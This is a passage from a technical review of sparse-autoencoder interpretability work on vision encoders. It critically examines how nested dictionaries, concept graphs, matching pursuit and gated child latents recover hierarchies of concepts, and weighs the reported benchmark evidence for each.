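An average depth does not distinguish a broad latent from one that mixes unrelated species. If a latent's 16 strongest images are eight mallards and eight oaks of one species, the 56 pairs within a species have depth 7 and the 64 mixed pairs have depth 0, so the average is 3.3. That is almost exactly the depth of the first three latents in the experiment, and a reader would take the latent to represent some class of organisms when it actually represents two unrelated species.

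Using only the 16 strongest images probably causes an error in the other direction. A latent for birds might fire on a large share of the collection, and its 16 strongest images are a tiny and unusual sample of that share. If pictures of ducks on open water happen to activate the latent most strongly, all 16 could easily be of that kind, and the measure would place a broad latent deep in the tree. This may partly explain why the first level scores 3.33. Sampling images from the whole range of activations would show how large the effect is.

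Some of the early latents may also have nothing to do with species. A latent for a blurred green background or a hand holding a specimen could be among them if enough photographs share that feature. Such a latent would probably look shallow in the species tree because its images would show unrelated organisms. The average depth for 16 images drawn at random would help to judge this, but Pach and colleagues don't report it.

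The measure also can't establish parent–child links, since it places each latent separately. Comparing only the images that activate each latent most strongly would be a poor way to find such links. In a separate check on an ImageNet autoencoder with 12,288 latents, Pach and colleagues compared the top 16 images of every pair of latents. About 16,000 of the 75 million pairs shared an image, which they take as a sign that the latents stand for different concepts. Random draws from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would produce about as many overlapping pairs. A latent for dogs and a latent for terriers can therefore be closely related without sharing any top images.

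### The monosemanticity score

The monosemanticity score uses many more images than the depth measure. It starts with a large set of images, such as the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and a separate vision encoder that acts as a judge of similarity. For every pair of images n and m, the judge supplies the cosine similarity sₙₘ of their embeddings. The latent's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Writing aₙ for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

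score = (sum of aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ over all pairs) / (sum of aₙ × aₘ over all pairs)

A pair counts heavily only if the latent fires strongly on both images. Suppose there are four images: two koalas, a bus and a teapot. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the bus. One latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and 0 on the rest. Only the koala pair has any weight, so the score is 0.9. A second latent has the same activations on the koalas but also fires on the bus, at 0.5. Three pairs now have nonzero weights, of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so its score is (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04) / 1.7, or about 0.48.

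The early preprint gives a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs rather than by the sum of the weights. In the example, the koala latent would get 0.12 and the mixed one 0.135, so the worse latent would score higher. The formula would also give every sparse latent a score close to zero. A latent that fires on one image in a hundred fires on both images in only one pair in ten thousand, so its score could not exceed about 0.0001. The preprint reports scores as high as 1.00, so its results can't have come from the printed formula. Pach and colleagues corrected the formula in the published version.

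Scores are comparable only when the same model is used to measure how similar the images are. CLIP's original neurons average 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model, because most pairs of images get higher similarity scores with CLIP. The table above uses DINOv2. With CLIP, the averages for the five levels are 0.67, 0.68, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.74, which is the same order over a narrower range.

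Pach and colleagues tested whether people agree with the score in a study on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw two sets of images, each containing the images that most strongly activated one latent or neuron, and chose the set that was more focused on a single thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each decided by a majority of three answers. People agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

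The 82.8% figure assumes that gaps of every size from 0 to 0.9 are equally common. The gaps between levels in the species experiment are much smaller, with the first and last levels averaging 0.06 and 0.24. For pairs with a gap of 0.1 to 0.2, people agreed with the score only about 66% of the time. An average over a thousand latents can still be informative when individual comparisons are noisy, but a person comparing one typical latent from each end of this dictionary might well not notice the difference.

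A more basic difficulty with using the score as evidence of a hierarchy is that general latents and muddled ones can both score low. A latent that fires on all animals and nothing else would get a low score, because a jellyfish and a horse look very different, and so would a latent that fires on a random mixture of things. Scores could therefore rise from the first level to the last because the latents run from general to specific, or because they run from muddled to clean.

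### Nested and flat dictionaries on CLIP

Pach and colleagues also used the score to compare nested dictionaries with flat ones (ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders). They trained both on ImageNet embeddings from five places in CLIP ViT-L/14, with a budget of 20 active latents per image. Dictionary widths ranged from one to 64 times the number of neurons in the layer. In these runs, the nested sizes were fixed fractions of the dictionary and were not based on a taxonomy.

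Each cell below gives the highest score of any latent in the flat dictionary, followed by the highest in the nested one. The best original neuron scores 0.01 in every layer.

| CLIP layer | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
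| 22 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Final output | 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The nested dictionary scores higher in 24 of the 30 cells, ties in five and scores lower in one. But each cell reports only the highest-scoring latent out of hundreds or thousands. This maximum tends to rise with the number of latents, so the improvement from left to right is partly automatic. At 64 times the width, the perfect scores could come from latents that fire on only a few nearly identical pictures.

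The averages over all latents are much closer. These are the figures for CLIP's final output:

| Width | Average score, flat | Average score, nested | Explained variance, flat | Explained variance, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| ×2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| ×4 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| ×8 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| ×16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 78.6% | 77.6% |
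| ×64 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 79.1% | 78.2% |

Nesting raises the average by 0.03 or 0.04 at most widths but not at the largest. Results at the other layers are similar, with gains of up to 0.04, except at layer 23, where the widest nested dictionary scores 0.05 lower than its non-nested counterpart. With CLIP as the judge, the two designs score almost the same on average.

The nested dictionary also reconstructs less accurately, and a dictionary can usually score higher if it gives up some accuracy. Halving the number of active latents in the narrowest nested dictionary from 20 to 10 lowers its explained variance from 66.8% to 60.6% and raises its average score from 0.16 to 0.19. At that rate, the 3.3 points of explained variance lost to nesting at this width would account for a bit less than half of the nested dictionary's 0.04 advantage in score. So nesting probably makes the latents somewhat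 more focused, but the effect is small compared with the difference between either autoencoder and the original neurons.

### Would a flat dictionary show the same order?

The species experiment has no flat dictionary for comparison, and some link between a latent's position and its breadth could arise without nesting. Nested training puts widely useful latents first, and these fire often. Under any training loss, a latent that fires often cannot be very narrow. For example, a latent that fires on a third of all nature photographs cannot be specific to one species of duck.

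One could therefore train a flat autoencoder with 1,536 latents on the same embeddings, sort the latents by how often they fire, and cut the list after the first 3, 16, 69 and 359. If the average depth again rose from about 3 to about 4, frequency would explain the order in the nested dictionary, and sorting after training would work just as well. The result is hard to predict. Feature absorption and splitting might leave a flat dictionary with few broad latents to put at the front, which would give nesting an advantage. The measure's reliance on 16 images could also obscure the difference between the two dictionaries.

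Pach and colleagues tried only one set of sizes in this experiment, so there is no evidence that matching them to the tree helped, and there are reasons to doubt it. A latent for a kingdom with few photographs would do little to reduce the total error. Three latents for birds, insects and flowering plants might well reduce the error more than three for animals, plants and fungi. An image also belongs to only five groups from kingdom to family. If the usual budget of 20 active latents applied here too, many of them could represent things outside the tree, such as pose, lighting and habitat.

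A second run with dictionary sizes unrelated to biology would help to settle this. The fractions from the ImageNet experiments would give sizes of 96, 288, 672 and 1,536 latents. If depth rose just as much across those sizes, the counts of kingdoms and phyla would be irrelevant.

### Latents that match branches of WordNet

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter comparison with a known tree. It uses WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns from general to specific and includes all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For instance, Pembroke corgi is below corgi, which is below dog.

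For each latent, Olson and colleagues find the smallest branch of the tree that contains every class on which the latent fires. Ontological coverage is the share of that branch's classes on which the latent fires. For example, a latent that fires on four of the five classes in its branch has a coverage of 0.8. A second measure, the average distance from the classes up to the top of the branch, shows how general the latent is.

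Coverage deals with the problem of the mallards and the oaks, because the smallest branch containing two unrelated species is enormous and a latent that fires on only those two has a coverage close to zero. But the measure can be too harsh, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge, because one stray class can ruin the score of an otherwise clean latent. A latent for a single class automatically gets a coverage of 1, though it provides no information about the higher levels.

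Autoencoders were trained on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, and their latents were compared with the original neurons and with random directions.

| | Total | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original DINOv2 neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

About one latent in a thousand matches a branch, which is rare but about 80 times the rate for random directions, so the result is very unlikely to be an accident. It is unclear from the table whether latents for single classes are left out. The count for layer 36 is easier to interpret, because it consists of 90 latents that each cover two or more classes and match their branch exactly. These include latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

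These matches are mostly in the later layers. At layer 24, latents tend to fire either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones, and few fall in between. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also compares every layer of DINOv2 with the ImageNet taxonomy, and likewise finds hierarchical structure in the later layers.

Olson and colleagues trained ReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders, none of which was nested. The gated design computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. A flat dictionary can therefore contain latents that correspond to whole branches of a human taxonomy, and the species experiment is no evidence that nesting is necessary for this. However, the branches they name are small groups of things that look alike. A nested dictionary is meant to protect broader latents from absorption. For example, a latent for mammals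 would fail the test if absorption stopped it from firing on dogs.

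## A concept graph built from image patches

Comparing latents with the tree of species and WordNet places each one in a human-made hierarchy but doesn't connect the latents to one another. Wittenmayer and colleagues use activations to make those connections in a system called CFM, short for "concept foundation model" (INSIGHT in an earlier version of the paper). They train a nested dictionary on CLIP's patch embeddings, then build a concept graph from its latents. Many of the resulting links look sensible, but it is much less clear that the nesting produces them.

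### From patches to latents

CFM uses CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides each image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. CLIP's training compares only a summary of the whole image with the caption, so a patch's embedding may not match the words for what the patch shows. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore use each patch's value vector from the last attention layer. These vectors supply the summary's information and can still be compared with text, but they are noisy. The vector for a patch in the middle of a dog can be some distance from the embedding of the word "dog".

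Wysoczańska, Siméoni and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-DINOiser*, reduce this noise with the help of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They replace each patch's vector F by a weighted average over all the patches in the image:

F⁺ₚ = (sum of Aₚq × Fq over all patches q) / (sum of Aₚq over all patches q)

The weight Aₚq is the cosine similarity between DINO's embeddings of patches p and q, so a badly embedded patch of the dog's ear draws on the rest of the dog and very little on the lawn. A small convolutional layer can learn to predict these weights from CLIP's patch embeddings, which avoids running DINO on every new image. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained theirs on only 1,000 ImageNet images.

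The autoencoder takes the smoothed vectors, each with 512 numbers, as input. Its 8,192 latents are arranged in six nested dictionaries, which contain roughly the first 66, 310, 800, 1,790 and 3,750 latents, and then all 8,192. BatchTopK keeps an average of 12 latents active per patch. The training data consists of about two billion patches from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images.

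Twelve latents per patch make a readable description, whereas about a thousand fire for a whole image in the nested-sparsity autoencoder of Zaigrajew and colleagues. But using so few latents reduces accuracy. The patch autoencoder explains about 73% of the variance on CC12M. In versions trained on ImageNet, a budget of 12 latents leaves 14.8% unexplained, a budget of 64 leaves 7.8%, and a budget of 256 leaves 1.2%. Describing a whole image also takes about 2,350 activations, 12 for each of 196 patches, although neighbouring patches share many of their latents.

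### The share of a child's activity that its parent covers

For a possible parent p and child c, Wittenmayer and colleagues compute

link(p → c) = (sum of c's activations on patches where p is active) / (sum of c's activations on all patches)

The sums run over every patch of every training image. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the graph has an arrow from p to c if the result is at least 0.75.

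Suppose a child fires on three patches, with strengths 4, 3 and 1, and the parent is active on the first two. The link value is (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 1) = 0.875, so the arrow exists at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.9. Counting patches without weighting them by strength would give 2/3, which is below 0.75. If the parent had instead missed only the first patch, where the child is strongest, the weighted value would be 4/8. The arrow can therefore exist when the parent misses patches where the child barely fires, which may be noise, but not when it misses those where the child fires most strongly.

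Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the threshold by eye, taking the lowest value that kept spurious children out of the graphs. They report that 0.75 also works for other autoencoders and data sets, but the graph's size and the presence of any link near the threshold still depend on this judgement.

The formula is asymmetric, which gives the arrow its direction. Suppose the parent in the example also fires on ten other patches, always with strength 2. Its total is then 24, of which only 4 comes from patches where the child is active. The reverse value is therefore 1/6, which is too low for an arrow in the other direction. Two latents that nearly always fire together would pass the threshold in both directions and form a loop. This may be why Wittenmayer and colleagues say only that the graph is "typically" free of loops.

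Chance alone is unlikely to produce many links. If two latents fired independently, the link value would equal the share of patches on which the parent fires. With 12 of 8,192 latents active, that share averages 0.15%, so the threshold is about 500 times higher than chance for a typical parent. The threshold is less effective for very common latents. A latent that fired on three quarters of all patches would become a parent of nearly every other latent, because the formula doesn't account for how often the parent fires when the child doesn't.

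The threshold also limits how much absorption a linked pair can have. A "tennis" latent still counts as the racket latent's parent if the patches where it is off account for up to a quarter of the racket latent's total strength. Above that, the graph has no arrow between them. The graph therefore contains only pairs mostly free of hard absorption, so we can't use it to estimate how common absorption is in the dictionary.

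An earlier paper, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), used a similar approach on text. It describes "feature families" in embeddings of astronomy and machine-learning papers. These are groups of latents in which a general parent fires on the same documents as each of its children, while the children rarely fire together. Wittenmayer and colleagues replaced documents with patches and simple co-occurrence with the weighted share. They also let a child have several parents, whereas the earlier families were trees.

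### Cows, fields and wheels

The formula needs patches rather than whole images. Suppose a cow latent fires equally strongly on 100 photographs, and a field latent is active in 80 of them. Over whole images, the link value is 0.8, and "cow" becomes a child of "field". Over patches, the cow latent might fire 3,000 times, but the field latent is active on only 300 of those patches, mostly along the animals' outlines. The value falls to 0.1, and the false link disappears.

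Patches are not fully independent, though. CLIP's attention layers share information between patches before the autoencoder receives them, and the smoothing mixes similar patches further. A patch showing a wheel is partly averaged with the bodywork around it, so a latent for cars will probably be active there too. This may be one reason so many of the links join an object to its parts.

In the graph, "motor car" has a child latent for alloy wheels, which has its own child for the rim. These are parts of a car, whereas "sailboat" is a kind of its parent, "ship boat". "Military vehicle" has two parents, "motor car" and "military service". Some links are looser. "Solar panel" and "charging" are children of "electricity", although their pictures share no visual pattern with those that most activate the parent, and some links under "vintage lace" are based on material. Wittenmayer and colleagues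 selected these examples, so they illustrate the kinds of links the graph can contain but not how common those links are.

Because the graph mixes kinds and parts, one can infer only so much from a path through it. A sailboat is a kind of ship and a ship is a kind of vehicle, so a sailboat is a vehicle. A rim is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a car, but a rim is not a kind of car. The formula can't separate the two relations, because a turtle latent is active on turtle shells for much the same reason as on leatherback turtles. This hardly matters for checking whether a picture contains a turtle, but it matters a great deal for comparing the graph with a taxonomy such as WordNet's tree of kinds, where a shell under "turtle" would count as an error.

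### Names that take the parents into account

Naming a latent after the word closest to its decoder direction, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, works best for the first latents of a nested dictionary. The early dictionaries already reconstruct the coarse content, so a later latent tends to add only what is still missing. Its direction then represents a difference, such as what distinguishes a baked potato from potatoes in general, and the closest word can be unrelated to the concept, as with the baked potato latent, whose closest word was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

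A toy calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the offset b is zero, the parent latent, potato, has direction (1, 0, 0), and its child, baked potato, has direction (0, 1, 0). Suppose also that the text embedding of "baked potato" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and that of an unrelated word is (0, 0.71, 0.71). The child's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the correct name and 0.71 to the unrelated word, so the child gets the wrong name. Adding the parent's direction gives (1, 1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.99 to "baked potato" and 0.50 to the unrelated word.

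Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore search for the name closest to

v = b + 1.33 × (w_c d_c + the sum of link(p → c) × w_p d_p over all parents p)

Here d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and a parent, and w_c and w_p are the two latents' average activations on the 30 patches that activate the child most. A parent therefore contributes in proportion to how strongly it activates on those patches. The factor 1.33, chosen by trial, strengthens the directions relative to the offset.

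They also changed the text side, using a word list that combines common English words, words and multi-word expressions that people had rated as fairly concrete, and frequent words and word pairs from LAION-400M captions. They embed each entry in ten noun, ten verb and ten adjective templates, average the embeddings within each set, and use whichever set matches best. This way, a latent for running doesn't have to be named after a thing.

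Every latent gets a name in this scheme, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues named only about 2% of theirs after filtering. Some of the names are poor, though. Wittenmayer and colleagues show near-misses such as "accessory fruit", and a latent for a shape or texture that was named "pigs knuckles". Several latents below "sun lounger" have names that are far too general, even though their links look right. The correction also depends on the graph, so it can't help a child whose parent link is missing.

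Two tests suggest that the names are useful on the whole. In the first, people looked at a latent's top images and wrote a label of one or two words. A language model for comparing short texts scored these labels as closer to CFM's names than to random names from the same set, though random names are an easy baseline to beat. To compare methods in the second test, Wittenmayer and colleagues used the language model gpt-5-mini to check whether each of the ten strongest concepts was present in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Because the methods use different vocabularies, they measured each against random names from its own list. CFM beat its baseline by 42.8 percentage points, the nested-sparsity autoencoder by 26.2, and DN-CBM, which has a flat dictionary for whole images, by 20.4.

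The full CFM system clearly outperforms the other two. But it differs from them in its patches, smoothing, vocabulary, templates and use of parents, and neither test compares its names with those from the same latents without the parent correction. The evidence for the correction is the simplified argument above and examples such as the potato.

### What people and a judge made of the links

Wittenmayer and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,000 latents, with five raters per question. For each latent, the raters saw the five images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted, and scored how consistent the regions were on a five-point scale. More than half of the latents were rated mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least 3. Latents that fire rarely scored slightly higher, probably because varied images count against a general latent,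 as they do in the monosemanticity score.

Raters also judged how closely related pairs of latents were, and they rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related. But two concepts can be related without one being the parent of the other, as with a cow and a field or two breeds of dog.

To check the direction of the links, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave 1,000 linked pairs to gpt-5.5, with the top five images for each latent. They asked it first whether each latent was consistent, then whether either latent was a kind of the other or a part of it.

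| Result for 1,000 linked pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least one latent inconsistent | 273 |
| Both consistent, but no clear parent | 351 |
| Clear parent, same direction as the graph | 300 |
| Clear parent, opposite direction | 76 |

The reported accuracy of 79.8% is 300 out of the 376 pairs with a clear parent. Guessing would give 50%, so the arrows carry some information about direction. But the judge confirmed only 30% of all sampled links, and 41% of those between two consistent latents. Some of the other links may be valid in ways that five images can't show, especially abstract ones like "electricity" and "charging". Even so, a randomly chosen arrow in this graph can't be relied on to join a general concept to a more specific one.

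### Finding the same part in different pictures

It is easier to measure whether a latent marks a definite region of the image. Wittenmayer and colleagues used PartImageNet, which has human-drawn outlines of object parts, and COCO-Stuff, which has outlines of objects and backgrounds such as grass. Their basic measure is intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a latent covers 40 pixels, a dog's head covers 50, and they share 30, the intersection over union is 30/60, or 50%.

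Locality measures how well each outlined part in each image is matched by its best-matching latent, then averages the results. The best match for a part such as the head can be a different latent in each image. Consistency requires a single latent to match the part across all images where both the latent and the part occur.

| | CFM | Two whole-image autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Locality, COCO-Stuff | 44.5% | 17.9% and 20.0% |
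| Consistency, PartImageNet | 15.3% | 9.3% and 10.6% |
| Consistency, COCO-Stuff | 13.1% | 5.7% and 7.9% |

The whole-image autoencoders, DN-CBM and the nested-sparsity autoencoder, have no activations for individual patches, so Wittenmayer and colleagues traced each latent's activation back to the pixels with a separate attribution method. Errors in that method may partly explain these autoencoders' low locality. CFM also scored higher than two systems that locate concepts in the image: SALF-CBM, which uses a predefined list of concepts, and an earlier patch-level autoencoder for CLIP. On a different consistency measure, based on DINOv2's embeddings, the nested-sparsity autoencoder did about as well as CFM.

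The consistency figures are low in absolute terms. Even the best latent for an outlined part overlaps it by only about 15% on average, so most latents don't closely match the parts that people drew. Patches of 16×16 pixels are too coarse to follow a thin leg or a beak, which lowers the scores of any method that uses them.

### Classification and segmentation

An explanation built on latents is of little use if the latents lose the information needed for a task. Wittenmayer and colleagues tested whether the latents keep enough information for classification by training a linear classifier on each latent's maximum and average activation over an image's patches. Their baselines included a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embedding, and CLIP without further training, which matches images directly to class names.

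| Input to the classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Places365 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| DN-CBM | 79.5% | 55.1% |
| CFM | 78.9% | 55.4% |
| SALF-CBM | 76.3% | 49.4% |
| CLIP, matched to class names | 68.6% | 41.2% |

CFM scores 1.3 points lower than CLIP on ImageNet and 0.3 points higher on Places365, a scene dataset. DN-CBM does slightly better than CFM on ImageNet, so using patches doesn't improve accuracy here, but it does add a map of where each contributing latent was active. SALF-CBM's lower scores are hard to compare because it uses a different CLIP backbone, ResNet-50.

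Open-vocabulary segmentation labels every region of an image with words from any supplied list. Wittenmayer and colleagues reconstruct each patch's embedding from its latents and pick the word with the nearest text embedding. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the overlap with human labels is 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the same smoothed CLIP embeddings without an autoencoder and 27.1% for unsmoothed CLIP. The advantage over unsmoothed CLIP is therefore already present before the autoencoder is applied. The autoencoder preserves nearly everything the task needs, although it misses a noticeable share of the variance.

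The reconstruction is a sum, so its similarity to a word splits into one contribution per latent, equal to the latent's activation times the similarity between its direction and the word. These contributions show which concepts led to the label "boat". But directions in a nested dictionary are residual, so the sailboat latent may contribute little to "boat" because its parent already supplies most of that meaning, and a reader has to consider the parent and its children together. CFM also matches its backbone at captioning, and changing its latents can steer the captions.

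The results also hold for SigLIP-2, a newer and larger vision–language encoder. With it, CFM reaches 86.2% on ImageNet and 34.7% in segmentation, compared with 86.4% and 34.9% for the smoothed embeddings alone.

### Separating nesting from smoothing

Wittenmayer and colleagues also changed one component at a time, in autoencoders trained on ImageNet. Locality and consistency below are for PartImageNet.

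| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dictionary | 78.8% | 41.4% | 43.4% | 15.4% |
| Flat BatchTopK | 78.9% | 41.1% | 44.2% | 14.6% |
| Flat TopK | 78.7% | 41.3% | 45.8% | 14.3% |
| Flat, sparsity penalty | 77.4% | 41.3% | 48.0% | 2.8% |
| Nested, no smoothing | 77.7% | 28.3% | 43.2% | 11.8% |

Flat BatchTopK is the cleanest comparison because it differs from CFM only in the nesting. Nesting raises consistency by 0.8 points and lowers locality by 0.8. The other differences are just as small, and without repeated training runs they could easily be noise. Most of CFM's measured quality therefore doesn't come from the nested dictionary.

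Smoothing accounts for the segmentation result, which drops by 13 points without it. It also makes latents more consistent across images, but it doesn't improve locality. It spreads each latent's activity over more of the labelled regions in an image, presumably because averaging blurs the boundary between a part and the rest of its object.

Locality is a poor measure on its own because when many latents are active, one of them is likely to overlap any given part by chance. The autoencoder with a sparsity penalty has the highest locality in the table but almost no consistency. In the nested version, raising the budget from 6 to 128 latents per patch increases locality from 39.9% to 50.2% but lowers consistency from 16.0% to 13.1%.

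The ablations don't include a version that works on whole images, so only the comparison with other systems and the argument about cows and fields support the claim that patches help. The ablations also don't vary the vocabulary.

The ablations also omit the graph. Wittenmayer and colleagues write that TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders "fundamentally lack the ability to extract semantic hierarchies", but they don't report applying the link formula to one. The formula doesn't use the order of the latents, so a latent from the last and largest dictionary could be the parent of one from the first. When Grandien and colleagues applied the formula to autoencoders for whole-image embeddings, the graph from the flat TopK autoencoder contained about twice as many latents as the graph from the nested dictionary.

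## Matching pursuit, gated children and cascades as other routes to levels

In CFM, a flat dictionary did about as well as a nested one on almost every measure, so a Matryoshka loss may not be the best way to obtain levels. Other groups kept the loss mostly unchanged and instead changed the encoder or the arrangement of the latents. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, gated children can fire only when their parent does, and a cascade trains a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. All three have encouraging results on images, but there is little evidence that their levels match the ones people use.

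### Picking one direction at a time

An ordinary encoder computes every activation in a single pass. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, works in steps, and Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. It keeps track of a residual, the part of the embedding it has yet to explain, which at the start is the whole embedding. Each step has three parts:

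1. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction.
2. Pick the latent with the largest dot product and add that number to its activation.
3. Subtract that much of the latent's direction from the residual.

Suppose the decoder directions are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (0, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for cat, and a photograph's embedding is 2 × animal + 3 × dog, or (2, 3, 0).

| Step | Residual | Animal | Dog | Cat | Latent picked | Squared error afterwards |
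|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | dog, at 3 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | animal, at 2 | 0 |

Two steps recover the embedding exactly. Applying TopK with k = 2 to the dot products in the first row would have kept dog and cat. Cat scores 2.4 only because its direction overlaps with dog's, and subtracting dog's contribution removes the effect of that overlap before the next choice. A real TopK autoencoder's encoder has its own weights and can learn to correct for some of this, but it can't account for which latents have already fired.

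Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the winning dot product, here from 13 to 4 to 0, so another step never makes the reconstruction worse. One can therefore change the number of active latents after training. On DINOv2 embeddings, Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit's error kept falling as they allowed more latents, whereas TopK autoencoders could get worse beyond the k they were trained with.

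However, the steps do not correspond to levels. In the example, dog comes before animal because it is stronger in this photograph, as it did under nested sparsity.

### Parents perpendicular to their children

The hierarchy is supposed to come from the geometry of the dictionary. Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever latents i and j are on different levels

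Latents on the same level may overlap to any degree. In the example, "animal" is perpendicular to both "dog" and "cat", while "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The idea comes from work by Park and colleagues on language models, in which the vector for a specific concept is roughly the vector for the general concept plus a perpendicular part for what sets the specific one apart. The definition is stricter, since it also makes "dog" perpendicular to "vehicle".

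Matching pursuit gets the strengths right only if the directions have this property. Suppose the dog direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), which contains some of the animal direction. The embedding 2 × animal + 3 × dog is now (3.8, 2.4, 0), and the dot products are 3.8 for animal and 4.2 for dog. The encoder first picks dog at 4.2, which leaves (1.28, −0.96, 0), and then picks animal at 1.28. These are the right two latents, but dog is too strong (4.2 instead of 3) and animal is too weak (1.28 instead of 2). Matching pursuit is meant to avoid absorption, but here it still produces soft absorption.

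To test the design, Costa and colleagues generated vectors from a known tree. It has 11 parents, three of which have three children each, which makes 20 directions in a 20-dimensional space. Every vector contains one parent and at most one child, and 1.36 directions are active on average. They varied the similarity between siblings and checked which autoencoders recovered the tree:

- ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders suffered from absorption, with child latents pointing partly along their parents' directions.
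- The nested dictionary avoided absorption in some runs and failed in others. Where it worked, it pushed sibling directions apart, giving them negative similarities that the real ones didn't have.
- Matching pursuit recovered the dictionary exactly when siblings were perpendicular, and recovered both the levels and the sibling similarities when those similarities were 0.3. At 0.9, it preserved the separation between levels but got the similarities wrong.

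This test favours matching pursuit. Parents and children in the generated data are exactly perpendicular at every setting, so the result shows that the design works when its assumption holds. Matching pursuit could also continue until almost nothing was left of each vector, while the other autoencoders had to aim for an average of 1.36 active latents.

### Matching pursuit on vision encoders

Costa and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer, with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the embeddings. On all four, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs at a similar number of active latents. It also takes more computation per image, because choosing 20 latents means comparing the residual with the whole dictionary 20 times. A more thorough search should explain more variance whether or not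 the concepts form levels.

The measurement closest to the hierarchy is the Babel function, which is the largest sum of absolute overlaps between one latent and any r others in a dictionary. With r = 1, the animal, dog and cat dictionary scores 0.8 because of the overlap between dog and cat, but the two latents that fired for the photograph score 0. Similarly, Costa and colleagues found that the dictionaries of trained matching pursuit autoencoders had more overlap overall than those of standard designs, but less among latents that fire together.

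One would expect this pattern from a tree with similar siblings and perpendicular levels, but the algorithm would produce some of it in any dictionary, because subtracting a direction leaves its near-duplicates with dot products close to zero with what remains. Evidence for the hierarchy would have to show that the overlapping latents are siblings, such as two breeds of dog, and that the perpendicular ones sit on different levels. The Babel function can't show whether this is so. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a smaller study of the same design on handwritten digits, also claims hierarchical features.

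The most interesting result on real embeddings is about latents shared between images and captions, more than about levels. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on images and text together, most latents fired for only one of the two. Costa and colleagues repeated this on COCO photographs and captions, and found that many more latents responded to both with matching pursuit. They attribute this to early steps removing whatever marks an embedding as an image or a caption, which leaves more similar residuals.

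### Children that fire only with their parent

Another way to obtain levels is to build them into the architecture. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, did this for language models. Their autoencoder has a top-level dictionary of parents, and each parent has a small dictionary of its own. The reconstruction is

x̂ = sum over active parents j of (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼsⱼ)

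TopK first chooses the active parents. For each one, a matrix Pⱼ reduces the input x to a few numbers (four or eight in the experiments). A small autoencoder then describes these numbers with a single child latent, which gives sⱼ, and a matrix Uⱼ maps sⱼ back to full size. For example, breed latents under "dog" can be active only when "dog" is active. The strongest breed then adds its part, so a corgi is represented as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

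The gate also saves computation. One version has about 16,000 parents with 16 children each, but only 32 parents are active for any input, so the other parents' small dictionaries don't have to run. On Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, the design reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder and showed less absorption.

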